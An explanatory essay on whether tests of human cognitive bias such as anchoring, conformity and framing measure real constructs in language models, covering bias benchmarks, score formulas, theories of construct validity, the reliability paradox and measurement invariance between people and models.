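# Do tests of human cognitive bias measure anything in language models?

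## What bias tests are and how language models came to take them

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge or choose differently because of something that should not matter. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the subject famous in the 1970s with short written problems that many people get wrong in the same direction. Psychologists have since described many biases, and one popular chart lists 188. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same kind of problem to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have often reported the results as biases of the models.

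Three of the best-known biases are anchoring, conformity and framing. In anchoring, a number that a person has just considered pulls their own estimate towards it. People who are asked whether a jar holds more than 900 sweets tend to guess a higher number than they would if nobody had mentioned one. In conformity, a person shifts their answer towards a group's answer. For example, a diner who wanted the fish orders the steak after everyone else has done so. In framing, a person's judgement changes when the same facts are described in a different but equivalent way. Shoppers may rate mince labelled "75% lean" above mince labelled "25% fat".

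A single answer can't reveal any of these biases. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 1,000 sweets may have been influenced by the earlier figure of 900, or may simply be bad at judging jars. Experimenters therefore write two versions of a question that differ only in the suspected influence, which is absent from the control version and present in the treatment version. They infer the bias from the difference between the answers. With people, they usually give each version to a different group, because someone who has answered one version would remember it when answering the other. The same model can answer both versions, because each can be given in a fresh conversation.

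### How a model produces an answer

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable option, so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. At higher temperatures the answers vary, and an experimenter can ask the same question a hundred times and study the range of answers.

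Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text, which for OpenAI's GPT-3 was hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests and suitable replies, so that it learns to respond to questions. A conversational model is a chat model that answers directly. A reasoning model has had additional training to work through a problem step by step before it answers.

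Human habits of judgement could enter at either of the first two stages, since people wrote most of the pretraining text and many of the example replies. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the two stages' effects. They took two pretrained models and tuned each one once on its own instruction data and once on the other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did.

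### One item and its score

Most of the tests in that experiment came from a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). In one of its anchoring items, the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The control prompt contains the question "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" and eleven options, from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt adds another question before it, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" The story gives no reason for the number 74. If the model chooses higher allocations when the extra question is included, the researchers count the increase as anchoring.

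To turn the answers into a bias score, call the control answer C and the treatment answer T. For an item like this one, where the expected effect is upward, the simplified formula that Itzhak and colleagues give comes to

score = (T − C) / max(T, C)

Dividing by the larger answer keeps the score between −1 and 1. A positive score means the answer shifted in the direction expected of people, a negative score means it shifted the other way, and 0 means it didn't shift. (The original formula also multiplies by 1 or −1, to flip the sign for tests where the expected effect is a decrease.) The following made-up example shows a model's answers to four such pairs of prompts.

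| Pair | Control answer | Treatment answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 20 / 70 = 0.29 |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 20 / 60 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | −10 / 50 = −0.20 |

The mean, about 0.10, is the model's anchoring score. It conceals one pair that did not move and one that moved the wrong way.

Changes of equal size can receive different scores. A rise from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, while a rise from 70% to 90% scores only 0.22. A fall from 90% to 80% brings the answer closer to 74 but scores −0.11, because the sign of the simplified score depends only on whether the answer rises or falls. The full formula of Malberg and colleagues lets the test designer replace each answer with its distance from a chosen reference value. With 70% as the reference, the same fall halves the distance and scores +0.5, so the researcher's choice can determine whether the bias score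 is negative or positive.

When a question has a tempting option instead of a numerical scale, the score is simpler. It is the share of treatment answers that pick the tempting option minus the share of control answers that do. If 60 of 100 treatment answers and 45 of 100 control answers pick it, the score is 0.15. Itzhak and colleagues scored two of their 32 biases this way.

### Thirty biases, twenty models

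Malberg and colleagues chose their 30 biases from the chart of 188, largely by counting how many publications on management mention each one. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write settings for eight managerial jobs in each of 25 industries, with a decision to make in each setting. They then made five test cases for every combination of bias and setting, 30,000 in all. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic of the test.

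The other two biases defined above, conformity and framing, are tested differently. For conformity, listed in the benchmark as "bandwagon effect", the model reads two opinions and learns that most colleagues hold, say, opinion A. The second version swaps the contents of A and B but leaves the majority with A. A model should switch its choice if it judges on content and stay with A if it sides with the majority. Both prompts mention a majority, so even the "control" includes social pressure. For framing, the model evaluates something based on a percentage, given once in positive form and once as the equivalent negative figure.

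The researchers tested twenty models from eight developers at temperature 0 and let them reason in writing before choosing an option. They reversed the order of the options in a random half of the cases because models often show a response bias, a tendency to choose one position, one label or one end of a scale regardless of the item's content. The project cost $793.55 in model access fees, far less than a comparable study with human volunteers would, and the low cost surely helped the practice spread.

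The twenty models' average scores were 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for conformity, compared with roughly 0 for a program that answered at random. Individual models differed widely. On conformity, Malberg and colleagues (2025) report scores from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two of the 30 biases were strongly reversed. For instance, most of the models favoured change where people tend to stay with an existing arrangement.

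The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), was among the least biased by this measure. It failed to choose any option in a third of the cases, and Malberg and colleagues suspected that its answers involved little reasoning. A score near zero can result from very little judgement as well as from good judgement.

### From GPT-3 to large batteries

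Researchers began by giving language models famous problems from tests of human bias. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve of them, including one about Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman. Like most people, GPT-3 rated Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six.

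Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 could pass for a human participant, because its training text had probably included these problems or similar ones, and small changes to a problem could change its answers. For example, it solved a well-known logic puzzle with four cards but got it wrong when the cards were listed in another order. Binz and Schulz therefore also tested GPT-3 on choices between gambles, and found three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in people, including framing. Evidence of anchoring came later. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported several human-like effects in GPT-3, most of them related to how people process numbers, but no anchoring.

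In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) used questions with an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, on what day was the cave half full? The tempting answer is day 30, but the correct answer is day 59. Because these questions have a right answer, a single reply can count as an error, which is not true of the 74% question. The researchers wrote 150 new questions of this type, to avoid ones that might have been in the models' training data, and gave them to a series of OpenAI models and several hundred people. They later extended the paper to newer models.

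The earliest models gave the tempting answer in less than 5% of their replies, the largest GPT-3 models in 70% to 90%, ChatGPT-3.5 in 15% and ChatGPT-4 in 0%. People gave it 55% of the time. The early models and the chat models had low rates for different reasons. The early models mostly gave replies that missed the question, such as "a lot", and a model has to be able to follow the question before the tempting answer can mislead it. The chat models mostly worked the problem out in writing. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, its rate of tempting answers rose, but only to 10%.

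In *Machine Psychology*, a review of the field, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) concluded from such results that human-like biases had largely disappeared from the latest models. They suggested that the problems might have become too easy, or that the problems and their solutions might have leaked into the training text. In the same year, however, Malberg and colleagues reported each of the 30 biases they tested for in at least some current models. The two findings are easier to reconcile given how the questions differ. Better arithmetic helps a model reach the correct answer of day 59, but it can't help a model find the correct share of testing equipment for a new protocol, because the story does not contain one.

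The test batteries kept growing. Malberg and colleagues set out to extend an earlier framework that covered five biases in one setting, student admissions. *CogBias* (2026) sorts its tests into 11 categories and four families. One family consists of biases that arise from the way developers train models, and these may have no counterpart in people. Every test comes with and without the trigger for the bias, so a researcher can see whether the trigger changes the answer. Every task also has a correct answer that a program can compute, so the researcher can see whether the change made the answer worse.

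### Who uses the scores

Malberg and colleagues published their dataset to help developers build less biased models, and they advised managers to consider bias scores when choosing a model for decisions. People who evaluate AI systems at work also use bias tests. Companies and researchers now have models grade essays, rank answers and act as agents that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* (Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues, 2026) gives these roles as a reason to study cognitive effects in models. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), Takenami, Huang and colleagues instructed model agents selling goods in a simulated market to use anchoring as a bargaining tactic, and found that it influenced the outcome of negotiations between models.

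Some social scientists use models in place of human participants, prompting them to answer as members of particular social groups. These researchers want the models to show human-like biases, even though the same biases would be defects in an AI judge, because a model that never showed framing effects would be a poor stand-in for people who do.

Both kinds of user need to learn more from a score than how a model answered one set of prompts. Suppose a model's average allocation rises from 50% to 57.5% after a question that mentions 74%. The rise is a fact about the model's outputs, and anyone can check it by running the prompts again. Someone who calls it "anchoring bias" is claiming that the model has a lasting susceptibility to numbers, which would appear with other numbers in other stories, and often also that it is the same susceptibility psychologists study in people. An unobserved property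 that a test is meant to measure is called a construct.

Before publication, Malberg and colleagues revised their 30 tests until all four of them agreed that each design was valid. They were judging the questions, so their agreement doesn't establish why a model answers as it does. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues ask more generally, "does seeing behavior Y reliably imply having the construct X?" Answers to the 74% question have at least one possible explanation other than bias, since a model might treat the number as a hint about what a sensible manager would allocate.

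## What it means for a bias test to measure a construct

Long before language models existed, psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to help them choose between rival explanations of a test score. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. Theorists disagree about what the evidence has to establish. This disagreement often makes little practical difference when testing people, because nobody doubts that people make judgements that a number could distort, but it can determine whether a test of a language model counts as valid at all.

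### Four accounts of validity

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) with an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures do not rise and fall together.) Anyone can report that figure without mentioning a construct. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation becomes relevant, which is that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail.

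Cronbach and Meehl then imagined that Test X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern better than ambition would. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the web of relations that a theory predicts. "Nomological" comes from a Greek word that Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates as "lawful". A test gains support when its results fit the network. When a result doesn't fit, the researcher can't tell from that result alone whether the problem is in the test, the other measure or the theory.

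Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued that validity is a single "overall evaluative judgment", and *Validity of Psychological Assessment* names six aspects of it. Roughly, they concern whether the items cover the construct, whether respondents reach their answers in the expected way, whether the scoring fits the structure of the construct, whether the scores generalise, whether the scores relate to other measures as they should, and what happens when people act on the scores. The last is the most contentious because it makes the social effects of using a test part of its validity.

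The measurement theorist Michael Kane treated validation as an argument with explicit steps. The tester says what a score is supposed to show, lists the inferences that lead from the answers to that conclusion, and checks the weakest of them. For the 74% question, a tester might use a model's answers to infer its average on all such items, then use that average to infer its decisions in a real company. A tester who makes only the first inference needs less evidence than one who makes both.

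*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. On this definition, correlations can be evidence of validity but don't constitute it. For example, the loudness of thunder correlates with the intensity of lightning because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance from the observer, but an instrument that records thunder doesn't measure lightning. Conversely, a ruler can measure rods that are all equally long, even though the readings don't vary and so can't correlate with anything.

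Suppose that anchoring scores for a set of models agree across many items, correlate with other anchoring tests and do not correlate with unrelated tests. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", but a researcher could follow their method by using these correlations to start a network for models, then comparing it with the human one. Messick's account would also require evidence about how the models reach their answers. On Kane's account, the evidence would be enough if the researcher claimed only that the models' answers shift on items of this kind. On the causal view, the test is valid only if the models have a susceptibility to numbers that produces the scores, and the correlations do not show whether they do.

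Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, combines the last two positions in a review of psychological research on language models. A scale validated for people isn't valid for a model just because the model can answer it plausibly, since a change of respondent changes what the score could mean. Lin's example of a missing attribute is anxiety. A model may agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes, among other things, a persistent self, which nobody has established that current models have. Susceptibility to anchors presupposes less, since it could be just a tendency to give higher answers after higher numbers. The objection about anxiety therefore doesn't automatically apply to it, although some critics reject applying any human attributes of this kind to models.

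Even for people, theorists disagree about where the cause of a test score must act. Borsboom and his colleagues had argued that differences in intelligence can cause differences in IQ scores even if "intelligence" is not a component of anyone's thinking. Weinberger objected that an unobserved variable can be a cause only if it acts within each individual. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) replies to him. Borsboom's weaker condition would let researchers explain language models' bias scores by whatever distinguishes one model from another, such as size or training data, whereas Weinberger's would require them to find a cause that operates inside each model.

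### Reliability and the other evidence

All these accounts require scores that are more than noise. Researchers assess reliability, the consistency of a measurement, in several ways. Internal consistency is the agreement between items in the same test. Psychologists usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 if the items agree perfectly, and often treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable value. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores from two occasions. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores on two versions of a test that should be equivalent.

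At temperature 0, a model's test-retest reliability should be nearly perfect, but only because its outputs are no longer sampled at random. Comparing parallel forms of a test is more informative. Lin describes an experiment in which researchers changed the option labels in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same construct, as scores on two anchoring tests should. It has discriminant validity if it does not correlate with measures of something else, such as a habit of giving high numbers. It has predictive validity if it predicts something outside the test, such as the price a purchasing agent will later accept.

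Many developers of language-model benchmarks publish no evidence of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Only 53.4% came with any such evidence, even though the reviewers counted an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, which is the main purpose of a benchmark.

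### Effects and traits

Psychologists designed most bias tests to detect an experimental effect, which is a shift in a group's average. A trait is a lasting difference between individuals, so to measure one, a researcher has to show that some respondents shift more than others and that the same respondents do so each time. The made-up example below shows how many percentage points each of four people's estimates moves towards an anchor on two items.

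| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 12 |
| C | 11 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 11 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

All four people shift in the expected direction on both items, by an average of 10 points each time, so the effect is very robust. But the person who shifts most on item 1 shifts least on item 2. An employer who wanted to hire the least susceptible person would choose B based on one item and A based on the other.

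Robust effects and unreliable individual scores often occur together, for a reason that Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, set out with a standard formula for test-retest reliability:

reliability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance measures spread. If the individuals' true scores have a variance of 4, the error variance is 6 and nothing changes between sessions, the reliability is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.40. If the individuals are more alike and their true scores have a variance of only 1, reliability falls to 1/(1 + 6), or 0.14, although the measurement is no noisier. Experimenters favour tasks that affect everyone alike because the average effect is then easy to detect, but this similarity also makes it hard to rank people.

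Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, participants report the direction of an arrow while neighbouring arrows point the same way or the opposite way. In the first group of students, the reliability of the reaction times was 0.74 with matching neighbours and 0.66 with opposing ones. The difference between the two times, which the task is meant to measure, had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtracting one time from the other removes much of what distinguishes people, such as their general speed, so noise makes up a larger share of what remains. A bias score has the same weakness because it is also a difference, in this case between two answers.

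Low reliability also makes observed correlations weaker. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If two traits correlate at 0.50 and each test has a reliability of 0.40, a researcher can expect to observe a correlation of 0.20. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) warns that poor reliability also shrinks observed differences between groups.

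The paradox can be avoided. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of such tasks that gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials each. Models may also be easier to rank than students. Malberg and colleagues found that conformity scores varied widely between models, and a wide spread makes the numerator of the formula large. Still, showing only that models conform on average does not support a claim about a trait, such as "GPT-3.5 Turbo is more conformist than Mistral Small."

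### How well the human tests measure individuals

Anchoring is an example of a strong effect with unreliable individual scores. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) asked 78 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Zugspitze, a German mountain, and the average weight of a male polar bear. Each person first said whether the true value was above or below an anchor, which was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.8. The anchors shifted the average estimate on 14 of 17 items, even though the researchers had explained anchoring to the participants and asked them to resist it. The researchers then scored each person's susceptibility in four ways. The most reliable score had an alpha of 0.15. The other three had negative alphas, which the researchers set to zero.

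The sample was small, but a much larger analysis points the same way. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, combined 41 studies with 9,825 participants in all. The average correlation between a person's susceptibility on one item and on another was about 0.13. A standard formula shows what this means for a whole test. If k items have an average correlation of r, then

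reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.126, a test of six items, the median length in these studies, would have a reliability of about 0.46, and reaching 0.70 would take 17 items. Malberg and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 items per bias, which would give a reliability of 0.99 even if the items correlated as weakly as the human ones. But the formula assumes that errors on different items are independent. Items that share one design can share its flaws, and their average would then reliably reflect those flaws too.

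Röseler and colleagues found this problem in the few human tests with acceptable reliability. In most of them, the people who appeared more susceptible to anchoring simply gave larger numbers. Suppose the correct answers to two questions are 10 and 50, and the anchors are 20 and 100. Someone who tends to guess low will give answers far from both anchors and seem to resist them, so their score will be consistent but will measure a response bias. Using anchors both above and below the true value for each respondent helps separate this bias from anchoring, and the same precaution would make sense with models.

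*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023), a review of 108 studies of individual differences in bias, lists better figures for anchoring tests, with alphas of 0.48, 0.68 and 0.77. The test with the highest alpha had 24 items. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) used a version in which people first make an estimate without an anchor. They later see an anchor calculated from that estimate and give a final answer. The score is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the anchor that they move. If someone's first estimate is 100, the anchor is 150 and the final answer is 120, the score is 0.4.

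Röseler and colleagues left this type of test out of their analysis because the first estimate may itself act as an anchor. They think the score measures how much a person prefers outside advice to their own opinion. The dispute is partly about which behaviour counts as "anchoring", so a researcher who compares models with people has to choose a definition. Starting a fresh conversation prevents a model's first estimate from acting as an anchor.

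Results for framing are even more mixed, with Berthet and de Gardelle listing alphas from 0.17 to 0.85. One of the better-known framing tests is part of a battery for decision-making competence, which also tests skills such as applying decision rules and ignoring money already spent. An early version of the framing test had five pairs of problems and an alpha of 0.30. A later version had 14 pairs, used a six-point scale instead of a choice between two options, and had an alpha of 0.62. Berthet reports alphas from 0.54 to 0.77 across the seven parts of the later battery, and test-retest correlations of around 0.50.

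Berthet also objects to how that battery scores framing. It uses the absolute difference between a person's two answers, so someone who answers erratically but shows no consistent framing effect gets a positive score. Berthet uses the signed difference instead, because the theory behind the test predicts which way people's answers will shift. Conformity is not among the 41 biases in Berthet and de Gardelle's inventory.

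If people had a general proneness to bias, scores on different biases would correlate, and a researcher could add them into a single total. The evidence for a general factor is weak. Berthet reports that correlations between biases are low and that several studies found at least two underlying factors. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) wrote two versions of a survey of 13 bias tasks for *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* and gave them to 1,279 people. According to Berthet, the totals had alphas of only 0.37 and 0.23. The two versions also suggested different patterns of factors. A few studies do find a general factor, but in one case it disappeared when researchers added four bias tasks to six from the competence battery.

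A general factor among models would also be hard to interpret because it might reflect model size. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for size. If anchoring and framing scores correlated across models, the cause might be a shared susceptibility, or a difference in how larger and smaller models answer both kinds of question.

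Berthet and de Gardelle conclude that most published reliabilities exceed 0.70, with framing among the exceptions. They add that publication bias may have inflated these figures. Only 14 of the 78 studies that could have reported a reliability did so. Schimmack argues more broadly, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, that few psychologists test their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

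The trouble with anchoring scores may lie in the tests or in the construct. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (Stone, 2022) distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct itself. Röseler and colleagues consider several explanations that concern the construct: susceptibility to anchors may change rapidly within a person, everyone may be about equally susceptible, or there may be no such trait. If everyone is equally susceptible, a psychologist could study the effect in detail but could not use it to distinguish one person from another.

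### What "the same construct" could mean

Researchers who say that a model shows "the same bias" as people can mean at least three things. They may mean that the model's scores correlate with other measures in the same way people's scores do, as in Cronbach and Meehl's network. They may mean that the same conditions strengthen, weaken or remove the effect. Or they may mean that the same process produces the effect, which is closest to the causal view.

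A hypothetical lookup table containing the average human answer to every published anchoring question shows how much these readings differ. Given the question about the Zugspitze with the low anchor, the table would return the average estimate of the people who saw that anchor. Given the high anchor, it would return the other group's average. Its bias score would match the human score exactly, and no language model could resemble people more closely on these questions.

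A single table has only one score on each test, so it can't produce correlations across respondents. But a programmer could make a separate table of each participant's answers, and the collection would reproduce every correlation in the human data, including the low ones. If matching correlations were enough, these tables would share the human construct.

The tables would also pass many tests of conditions. Anchoring seems to disappear when people know the exact answer, and Weber and Röseler's warning did not eliminate it. A table would show both patterns if its maker had entered the results of the relevant experiments, but it would have no answer to return for a mountain that nobody had asked about. A test of conditions is therefore much more convincing when it uses combinations of content and circumstances for which no human results were available to copy.

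The tables fail on the process reading. Their answers depend on the anchor only because they came from people whose answers depended on it. Human susceptibility to the anchor caused the variation in the entries, so the tables hold information about a construct in those people. This makes the tables useful to a social scientist who wants to know how people answer those questions.

A language model can answer questions that nobody has written before, but a textbook problem may have been in its training text, as Binz and Schulz warned about GPT-3. So when a model's answers to textbook problems closely match human averages, we can't tell from the match whether the model shares a human susceptibility or has learned how people answer.

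The process reading excludes the tables, but it is difficult to apply because psychologists haven't agreed on the human process. According to one theory, people start from the anchor and adjust too little. A rival theory is that considering the anchor brings to mind information that fits it, and on a third account the anchor distorts how people use the response scale. The answer also depends on how abstractly one describes a process. Röseler and colleagues note that the usual susceptibility scores rest on a simple model, in which an estimate is a weighted mean of the anchor and the true value, plus error:

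estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × true value + error

Here w is the person's susceptibility. If the true value is 5, the anchor is 6 and the estimate is 5.1, then w is 0.1, assuming no error. A spreadsheet could do the same calculation. At this level, the spreadsheet and the person share a process, but at the level of nerve cells no computer program shares a process with a person. The claim that a model and a person share a process is too vague to test until someone specifies a level between these extremes.

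For now, the most practical standard is whether a model's bias changes under the same conditions as people's. Researchers can check this without settling the theory of anchoring, and using new test content makes it harder for the model to copy answers from its training data. A match wouldn't prove that the underlying process is the same, but a model whose bias varied with knowledge, warnings and the size of the anchor as people's does would be doing much more than reproducing average human answers.

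### Five claims about a bias score

Researchers can draw at least five different conclusions from a bias score, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example from the 74% question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An effect in these prompts | The model allocates more when the prompt mentions 74% | Enough matched pairs of prompts, with an estimate of uncertainty |
| 2. An effect that holds across wordings and content | The model also moves towards other numbers in other stories | New content, paraphrases, reordered options, and anchors both high and low |
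| 3. A stable difference between models | Model A moves more than model B | The same ranking on separate sets of items, and checks that a response bias does not explain it |
| 4. The same construct as in people | The model has the susceptibility that psychologists study | The same conditions strengthen or abolish the effect on content with no published results, preferably with evidence about the process |
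| 5. A forecast of behaviour in use | A model with a high score will overpay after seeing a high asking price | Scores from the test, compared with later behaviour in the task itself |

A numerical comparison of people with models, such as "models are half as susceptible", also depends on measurement invariance. This means that respondents with the same level of the construct give the same distribution of answers, regardless of their group.

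A claim on the list need not depend on the ones before it. Lin arranges research on models into levels that do build on each other, from describing a model's behaviour, to using it to simulate people, to using it to explain human thought. Each level inherits the requirements of the one below, which makes sense for increasingly ambitious psychological theories. The human evidence already shows that the five claims don't fit this pattern. Anchoring in people holds across rivers, polar bears and many other topics, yet researchers have struggled to find stable differences between individuals. Even if everyone turned out to be equally susceptible, people would still share the construct.

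Forecasts depend even less on the order. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an employer who has workers manipulate blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks, but the score may predict something that matters in the job. Similarly, a model might raise its allocation because it treats 74% as a hint from whoever wrote the prompt. It may have nothing like the human susceptibility to anchors, but if it also treats a supplier's asking price as a hint, its anchoring score will still predict that it overpays.

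A forecast may not need an effect that holds across wordings. A company whose software always inserts last year's budget into the same sentence needs to know how the model responds to that sentence. If an experiment on the company's exact prompts shows a shift, the result can be a good guide to future allocations until someone rewrites the prompt, even if the shift would vanish in a paraphrase.

However, even if a model shares the human construct, its test scores won't necessarily predict how it behaves. In one study, people's scores on the decision-making competence battery predicted how many bad outcomes they reported, such as returning a rented film without having watched it, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. A later study with other bias tasks found no such link, and personality traits predicted outcomes better. Both studies tested people, so the respondents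 certainly had whatever susceptibilities humans have.

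## Measurement invariance and the question of who the respondents are

Suppose people average 3.0 on a five-point item and language models average 3.8. The models may have more of whatever the item measures, or they may use the scale differently. Psychologists face the same problem when they translate a questionnaire for another country, and they have a standard procedure, measurement invariance testing, for checking whether the two sets of scores are comparable. Applying it to language models raises the question of what counts as one respondent, which hardly comes up with people.

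### What invariance means

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take the formal definition of measurement invariance from the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the level of the construct, g for the group, and F for the distribution of the answers given whatever follows the bar. If the equation holds and we know a respondent's level of the construct, learning their group won't help us predict their answers.

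To test this, researchers usually assume that the answer to each item i depends on the construct in a straight line:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The intercept α_i is the average answer of respondents whose ξ is 0. The loading λ_i is how much the average answer rises when ξ rises by 1, and ε_i covers everything else that affects the answer.

In a made-up example, people and models have the same level of the construct, 2.5, and the same loading, 0.8. The intercept is 1.0 for people and 1.8 for models, so the average answers are

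people: 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.0

models: 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.8

A reader who applies the human equation to the models' score of 3.8 will get (3.8 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 3.5. The models then seem to be 1.0 higher than humans on the construct, although the two groups do not differ.

Intercepts could easily differ in a bias test. A respondent with no susceptibility to numbers should have an average bias score of 0 on the 74% question. But a model that treats the number as a hint will score above 0 even if it has no such susceptibility. If most models do this and most people don't, the models' intercept will be higher.

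Loadings can also differ between people and models, which can hide a real gap. If the models' line were 2.0 + 0.4ξ, models and people would both average 3.0 at ξ = 2.5, but at ξ = 3.5 people would average 3.8 and models 3.4.

### Four levels

Researchers test for invariance in steps, each of which requires one more part of the equation to be equal across groups.

| Level | What has to be equal | What a researcher may then compare |
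|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | The general structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other variables in each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |
| Strict | Also the variance of ε_i | The spread and reliability of raw scores |

The usual way to test invariance is confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which items reflect which construct, then calculates how well this structure reproduces the correlations in the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1, and many researchers want at least 0.95. The researcher first fits the structure to both groups with separate loadings and intercepts, then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and so on. If fit gets much worse at some step, invariance fails there. *Reconsidering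 Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of survey data from many countries, allows the CFI to change by less than 0.02 at the metric step and by less than 0.01 at the scalar and strict steps.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports a scale that passes the invariance checks between men and women. The CFI started at 0.973 and never changed by more than 0.002 from one step to the next. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports the same kind of check on answers that a language model generated for simulated men and women. The CFI went from 0.954 to 0.953 at the metric step, then fell to 0.932 at the scalar step. By the usual limits, a researcher could compare how the construct relates to other variables in the two simulated groups, but not their averages. The comparison included no real people, so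 even a perfect result would have shown only that simulated men are comparable with simulated women.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) sets scalar invariance as the minimum for comparing people directly with models. When the answers fall into a few ordered categories, as on most questionnaires, the equivalent is threshold invariance. This means that respondents in both groups move from one category to the next at the same level of the construct.

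### Three candidates for a population

A loading describes differences between respondents. Its formula is

λ_i = Cov(X_i, ξ) / Var(ξ)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and Var is the variance. If every respondent has the same ξ, the variance is 0 and the loading is undefined. Researchers therefore need a population whose members differ on the construct. They have tried three: repeated samples of one model, one model playing many people, and many models.

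The easiest way to get many respondents from a language model is to sample the same model repeatedly. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times at temperature 1. One item reads "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people, so that trait accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. Across the GPT-4 runs the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%. The researchers had to drop 18 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

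They concluded that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality, though they conceded that treating a model as a population is debatable. But we should expect a low loading here even if the item works well for models. All 100 runs came from the same model, so they presumably shared whatever traits it has and differed only through random sampling. Similarly, weighing one person 100 times shows how noisy the scales are, but not whether they can tell a heavy person from a light one.

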